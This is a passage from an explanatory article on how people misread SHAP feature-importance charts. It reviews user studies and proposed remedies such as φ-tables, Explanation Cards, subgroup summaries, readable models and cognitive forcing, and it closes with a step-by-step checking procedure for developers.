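Waterfall plots had no significant advantage when people saw them first, even on questions about addition, where they should have done best because they show explicitly how the contributions add up to the prediction. They did slightly better than bars on direction and addition when people saw them second, perhaps because people had practised on another chart. In the second experiment, redesigned waterfall and force plots brought no notable improvement, although the force plot's disadvantage may have shrunk.

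The low scores for direction come partly from a question about what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. This can't be determined from a SHAP value alone, yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime must lower house prices. None of the charts solved this problem.

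Knowing more about AI didn't help either. In the combined data, people who reported more AI knowledge found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts for explaining single predictions. Their bars showed positive and negative contributions, unlike the bars in a ranked SHAP chart. The researchers leave beeswarm plots and other global charts to future work. Their results give reason to doubt that a more elaborate chart will be easier to understand, but they don't show that a ranked bar chart is as good as a beeswarm plot.

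### What do the successes have in common?

Summary scores may help partly by comparing groups. The housing histograms compared subsets of predictions, and the word lists contrasted two classes. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) is another example. Recourse is a change that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, such as paying off a debt to get a loan. The researchers planted racial bias in two models and asked 36 people to detect it from summaries of recourse.

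| Model and task | Summary by subgroup | Aggregated individual recourses |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network: detected the bias | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Neural network: described it correctly | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression: detected the bias | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Logistic regression: described it correctly | 66.7% | 44.4% |

With the neural network, about twice as many people detected the bias when the summary emphasized subgroups. This fits the idea that comparison helps, but the study was small and the two methods also found recourses in different ways. *SUBPLEX* (2020) applies the same idea in a visual tool that summarizes explanations by subpopulation. Its designers developed the tool with machine-learning researchers for debugging, feature selection and finding bias.

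People may benefit only when the display makes the useful comparison for them, rather than just letting them make it themselves. In the 2024 notebook experiment, practitioners who could filter the data in dashboards answered no more accurately than people with ordinary charts.

A simple model behind the scores may also help. When the model was logistic regression, which is linear, both recourse summaries revealed the bias equally often. In the 2020 survey, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs. But in the 2024 experiment, people with GAM charts did worse than people without a tool. Seeing a linear model's full formula also didn't help people notice its mistakes about unusual apartments.

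A specific question seems useful because it tells people what to look for. But some participants in Krause and colleagues' study found bias even though none of the questions listed in the paper mentions it. A specific question also doesn't guarantee success. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision* (2022), 240 people looked for biases in an image model. Neither of two advanced explanation methods beat a simple display of the model's predictions, although one helped people identify some features more accurately.

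Feedback alone can't explain why the word lists helped. Arora and colleagues' participants tried an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the result each time, including those given LIME or no explanation, who learned less. Feedback may still have helped people use the lists. To find out, researchers would have to give the same lists to people who couldn't see the effects of their edits.

It is a conjecture that these ingredients caused the successes, because no experiment changed one of them and kept everything else the same. Of these ingredients, comparison has the most support. All the successful displays also showed the direction of each feature's effect, which a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value leaves out, so they aren't direct evidence that such a ranking helps.

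### What can a ranked chart be used for?

A summary importance chart can still help with tasks that need only the information it contains, such as choosing what to inspect next. A developer with 2,185 features can reasonably start with those that move predictions most on average. If one turns out to be uninteresting, the developer has wasted only a few minutes on a plot. Never looking further down the list is a more serious mistake, because features with rare but strong effects can rank low.

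Summary scores can also help developers spot an absurd top feature. Suppose a patient's record number has the longest bar in the chart for a model that predicts the risk of death. If the chart uses interventional SHAP values, the long bar means that the model responds to the record number, though perhaps only for combinations of values that no real patient has. The model may have learned to do this because sicker patients went to a hospital that issues higher numbers. The developer can investigate this even without knowing the direction or size of the effect for any one patient. With observational SHAP values, the bar could be long only because the record number is correlated with a feature the model uses.

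This test gives developers a reason to stop if an absurd feature ranks at the top, but a sensible list doesn't justify approving the model. The model that learned a false pattern from wrongly filled ages would pass, because few people would object to age as a predictor of income.

Developers can't use a ranking to certify that a model is fair, because the same penalty produces a shorter bar when it applies to a smaller minority. If an additive model deducts 10 points from every applicant in a minority that makes up 1% of the data, the bar for belonging to that minority has a length of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10, or about 0.2. A harmless feature that half the applicants have and that changes the score by half a point gets a longer bar, 0.25.

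Leaving the minority feature out of the model would remove the bar but not necessarily the unfairness, since the model could use postcodes to similar effect. Mean absolute SHAP values don't use true outcomes, so a developer who wants to know whether the model makes more mistakes about one group has to compare its predictions with those outcomes. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found in *Explaining Models* that explanations can nevertheless make people more confident that a model is fair. They also report that unfairness throughout a model and unfairness in particular cases may call for different styles of explanation.

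A ranking also cannot show that a model doesn't use a feature. Even if the record number had the shortest bar instead of the longest, the model could still depend on it.

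## What could reduce the overconfidence?

A ranked chart can mislead because it leaves information out, because people draw conclusions it doesn't support, or because it makes further checking seem unnecessary. A remedy for one cause may not fix the others. For example, adding columns beside the bars won't help a developer who reads only the first bar.

### Adding direction and uncertainty

The φ-table, proposed in December 2025, supplies some of the missing information. It keeps the ranking by mean absolute SHAP value and adds a simple statistical description of each top feature. To make one, a developer takes the highest-ranked features (five in the published examples) and fits a linear model to the original model's predictions:

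```
prediction ≈ constant + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₅x₅
```

The developer first expresses the predictions and features in standard deviations. A coefficient β of 0.5 then means that the linear model's output rises by half a standard deviation when the feature rises by one and the other four features stay the same. Because the linear model is fitted to the original model's predictions and not to the true outcomes, its coefficients describe how the original model behaves. They don't show cause and effect in the world.

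Each coefficient comes with a 95% confidence interval, and the table marks the direction as ambiguous if the interval includes zero. Surrogate fidelity is the share of the variation in the original model's predictions that the linear model reproduces. To measure stability, the developer repeatedly resamples the rows and refits the linear model. The stability score is 1 if the coefficients stay the same across refits and falls towards 0 as they vary more.

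*φ-Table* gives an example in which a random forest predicts house values in California.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
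| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

The coefficient for average occupancy is close to zero, its interval includes both positive and negative values, and it changes a lot from one sample to the next, so the table doesn't support the claim that crowded homes lower the predicted value. A developer might still make that claim from a ranked chart, where average occupancy would have the second-longest bar.

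The model's predictions still depend on occupancy. A feature with a U-shaped effect can change predictions a lot on both sides of the U even though the best-fitting straight line is flat. An interaction or a few extreme values could also produce an ambiguous coefficient, so the developer would have to look at the dependence plot to find the reason.

The linear model reproduces 76.5% of the variation in the California example but only about 40% for a model of bicycle rentals, so there the coefficients leave out most of what the model does. Even when fidelity is high, the coefficients can be unreliable. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, a small change in how strongly each one correlates with the prediction can change their coefficients by ten times as much. The intervals also treat the trained model as fixed, so they don't show how much the coefficients might change after retraining.

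To use the extra information, readers have to learn several new quantities. *φ-Table* evaluates the method on simulated and real datasets but not on people. Many readers already misunderstand the score on a ranked chart, so they would probably struggle with a stability score too. Some might become more confident because a narrow interval looks authoritative.

### Stating which conclusions are safe

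Explanation Cards are meant to keep people from reading too much into an explanation. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also check which conclusions it supports and write them down in plain language. One of their cards includes advice for a loan applicant to save 100 German marks. It also includes a warning that this advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision.

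Their SHAP card is for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. Suppose a patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor might make three assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it can fail | How the provider checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: similar patients have similar SHAP values | The model may treat similar patients very differently | Plot the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients |
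| Extrapolation: the SHAP value is zero at 53, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 | A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features | Change the age of each similar patient and run the model again |
| Monotonicity: SHAP values rise with age, so predicted risk rises with age | A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features | Change the age of each similar patient and run the model again |

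The last two assumptions can fail even if the dependence plot for age looks perfectly clear. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so:

```
change in prediction = change in age's SHAP value
                       + changes in all other features' SHAP values
```

The SHAP plot for age shows how age's own SHAP value changes, but not how the other features' SHAP values change with it. Suppose making a patient ten years older raises the SHAP value for age by 0.22 but lowers the others by 0.30 in total. The predicted score then falls by 0.08, although the plot slopes upwards. Günther and colleagues found a case like this in a boosted-tree model. Among similar patients, older ones had higher SHAP values for age, but increasing one patient's age lowered that patient's predicted risk. This can't happen in a generalized additive model (GAM), because changing age leaves the other features'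 SHAP values the same.

To check for the problem, the provider varies the age of each similar patient while keeping everything else fixed, and plots the predictions as a curve. The provider shifts each curve to pass through that patient's dot in the SHAP plot, then draws one dotted line along the highest curves and another along the lowest. If the lines are close together, age affects all these patients in much the same way and the plot shows its effect fairly well. If they are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to predict what a change in age would do.

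On one finished card, the model classifies a patient as sick with a score of 0.565, where any positive score means sick. The card covers a region that includes men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. For age, the dotted lines are close together, and according to the card, the SHAP values "roughly reflect" age's effect on the prediction. On a card for another model, a forest of deep trees, the lines are so far apart that the card includes a warning to the doctor not to relate the plot to the model's behaviour.

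The lines cover only the patients the provider tested, so a new patient could fall outside them. The 50 nearest patients may not be very near, since a man of 29 and a man of 62 can share a region.

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers, such as hospitals, the information they need to interpret the output and use it properly. A card provides this information and states the limits of the explanation. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation from the deployer. The deployer could base that explanation on the provider's card.

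The researchers say the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The technical standards are still being developed, and the researchers claim only that cards could help, not that the Act requires them. Article 13 covers what providers tell deployers, so it wouldn't require developers to write a card for a chart they use among themselves.

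Günther and colleagues didn't test the cards on users and left this to future work. They acknowledged that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card. It needs a plot with several lines for every feature, which is a lot for a busy doctor to read.

A small study suggests that written guidance alone may not prevent overconfidence. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik tested an interface that showed SHAP values for single loan requests beside box plots of the values across the dataset. It explained the charts in pop-up text and flagged unusual values. After exploring it for 10 to 15 minutes, 16 people used the global charts to predict the model's output for six requests. Eleven had said they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of them did better than random guessing. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the text helped, but some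 people remained overconfident with it.

### Separate summaries for subgroups

A single summary can hide differences between groups, and separate summaries can reveal them. In the bicycle rental data, *Effector* shows that a neural network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on days off. One curve per feature accounts for 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Splitting the hour curve, first into working days and days off, adds 18.7 percentage points, and splitting the temperature curve adds another 1.1. To limit the number of charts, the software keeps a split only if it adds at least one percentage point.

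Splitting a bar chart is less useful. An example in *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) includes the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₁ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If this term were the whole model, and a developer recalculated the SHAP values within each group, the results would be:

| | Everyone | Cases where x₂ = 1 | Cases where x₂ = −1 |
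|---|---|---|---|
| Bar for x₁ | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Bar for x₂ | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of raising x₁ by 1 | +3 or −3 | +3 | −3 |

The bar charts for the two groups are identical, even though x₁ has opposite effects in the two groups. The bar for x₂ disappears because x₂ never varies within a group, so someone who saw only these charts might think it didn't matter. Subgroup summaries therefore need to show the direction of each effect and state in their labels which feature defines the groups.

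Choosing the groups is also hard. *Regional Explanations* (2026), which measures a feature's importance in each region by how much the error increases without it, calls selecting the regions a key challenge. A search through thousands of groups will find some large differences by chance, so developers should check those differences on data they kept out of the search. Each extra group also adds charts to read, which risks overloading the reader.

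The evidence from studies with people is encouraging but limited. Subgroup summaries helped people detect a neural network's bias in the small recourse study described earlier. *Divisi* (2025) reports that people using an interactive subgroup search could quickly identify the kinds of cases a model got wrong. The *Divisi* study was a qualitative look at how people worked, and it doesn't establish that subgroup summaries make developers' confidence more accurate.

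### Models that people can read

Another remedy is to replace the complicated model with one simple enough to read, such as a generalized additive model (GAM), a short list of rules or a linear formula. The developer then no longer needs a lossy summary, but may have to give up some accuracy or leave out interactions, and can still misread the model.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested how well 340 people understood simple descriptions of two neural networks. One network classified wines by quality and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. Participants saw a small decision tree, a table of linear weights, or one or the other at random. They predicted the network's output in 40 cases, with the description visible in some cases and hidden in others, and learned the right answer each time. Random guessing would be right 50% of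 the time.

People predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs correctly when they could see the decision tree, but only 63.9% of each when it was hidden. Weights were easier to remember. People who had learned them got 72.3% right on wine with the weights hidden, but only 65.6% right on mushrooms with the weights visible. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because its relationships were less linear.

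Participants also tried to reverse the network's output by changing one feature. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. So people who can predict a model's output can still be poor at judging what would change it.

The researchers chose cases in which the simple description agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. Most participants scored well below that, even though the researchers had excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check. The study didn't compare people's accuracy with how well they thought they understood, so it can't show whether readable models reduce overconfidence.

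GAM curves vary in how hard they are to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that curves required on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in average ratings across 144 curves:

```
predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)
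```

Three types of GAM produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature, and the predicted effort of reading them was 3.94, 4.40 and 7.14, respectively. A developer could make a GAM easier to read by smoothing its curves. But the spike at age 38 in the faulty income data would also add kinks, and smoothing it away would remove the only visible sign of the fault.

A readable model makes checking easier without ensuring that anyone does it, as the poor results of GAM users in the 2024 experiment suggest.

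### Committing to an answer first

Some interfaces try to make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by withholding it until they have made their own judgment. These designs are called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may help least the readers who are most likely to accept an answer too quickly.

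Cognitive forcing doesn't work reliably. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A milder approach is to withhold part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in studies of 264 and 210 people, who searched for shortest paths or corrected short texts.

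The effort of checking probably explains some of the mixed results. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found in five studies with 731 people that over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much people could earn. A prompt to think again is more useful when developers can check with a quick test than when they have to read 200 plots.

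Those experiments concerned recommendations, but a developer reading a ranked chart is interpreting data. An experiment with scatterplots is closer to that task. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) had some participants state what relationship they expected before they saw a plot, which showed either a real relationship or only noise. People who stated their beliefs first made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries. A developer could similarly sketch the expected curve for age before opening its dependence plot, so that a spike at 38 that contradicts the sketch would be harder to explain away.

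People can also commit to an explanation, but in the loan study by Chromik and colleagues this clearly lowered self-ratings only in the moderated group. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) supports adding a real test. When the researchers added noise to a system's estimates of whether words were positive or negative, people became worse at predicting its output but still felt it was just as predictable.

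Feedback can lower confidence without improving later decisions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found only a borderline improvement when people saw a chart comparing their own decisions with the AI's. None of these experiments tested developers with a ranked SHAP chart, so the case for using the technique in that setting rests on analogy.

### A procedure for a developer with a SHAP bar chart

The steps below combine these remedies with checks described earlier. The example is the income model that learned a false pattern at age 38.

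| Step | In the income model | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the chart, write down which features you expect at the top and how each should affect predictions. | You expect age near the top, with predictions rising smoothly through the thirties. | Human studies, though of scatterplots |
| 2. Check which value function the software used, and read each bar as an average size. | A long bar for age means that age moves predictions, not that it raises them. | Proof that the two versions can differ when features overlap |
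| 3. Open the dependence plots for the top features and for any that rank much higher by range. | The plot for age has a spike at 38. You also look at capital loss. | Judgment, with some support from seven interviews |
| 4. If the dots spread vertically, look for groups with different curves and check them on new data. | The effect of hours worked might differ between occupations. | Proof that the spread means the model isn't a GAM; judgment about the groups |
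| 5. Before calling a feature unused, shuffle every column separately and recalculate the scores. Before dropping it, retrain without it. | Two columns record education, so each may get only part of the credit. | Proof for the shuffle; judgment about how much lost accuracy to accept |
| 6. Predict how the model will respond to ten changes, state how sure you are of each answer, then run the model. | You expect little difference between ages 38 and 39, but the prediction drops. | Human studies, mostly of people who don't build models |
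| 7. Write under the chart which conclusions it doesn't support. | You note that the bars don't show direction, fairness or cause. | Judgment, since nobody has tested such a note on users |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Steps 1 and 6 need no new charts, so a developer short of time could start with them. In step 6, ten answers are too few to estimate overconfidence precisely, but a single surprise can expose a fault. In this example, the unexpected drop after age 38 would give the developer a reason to count the 38-year-olds in the data. The count would be higher than expected, and most of the extra people would be high earners.
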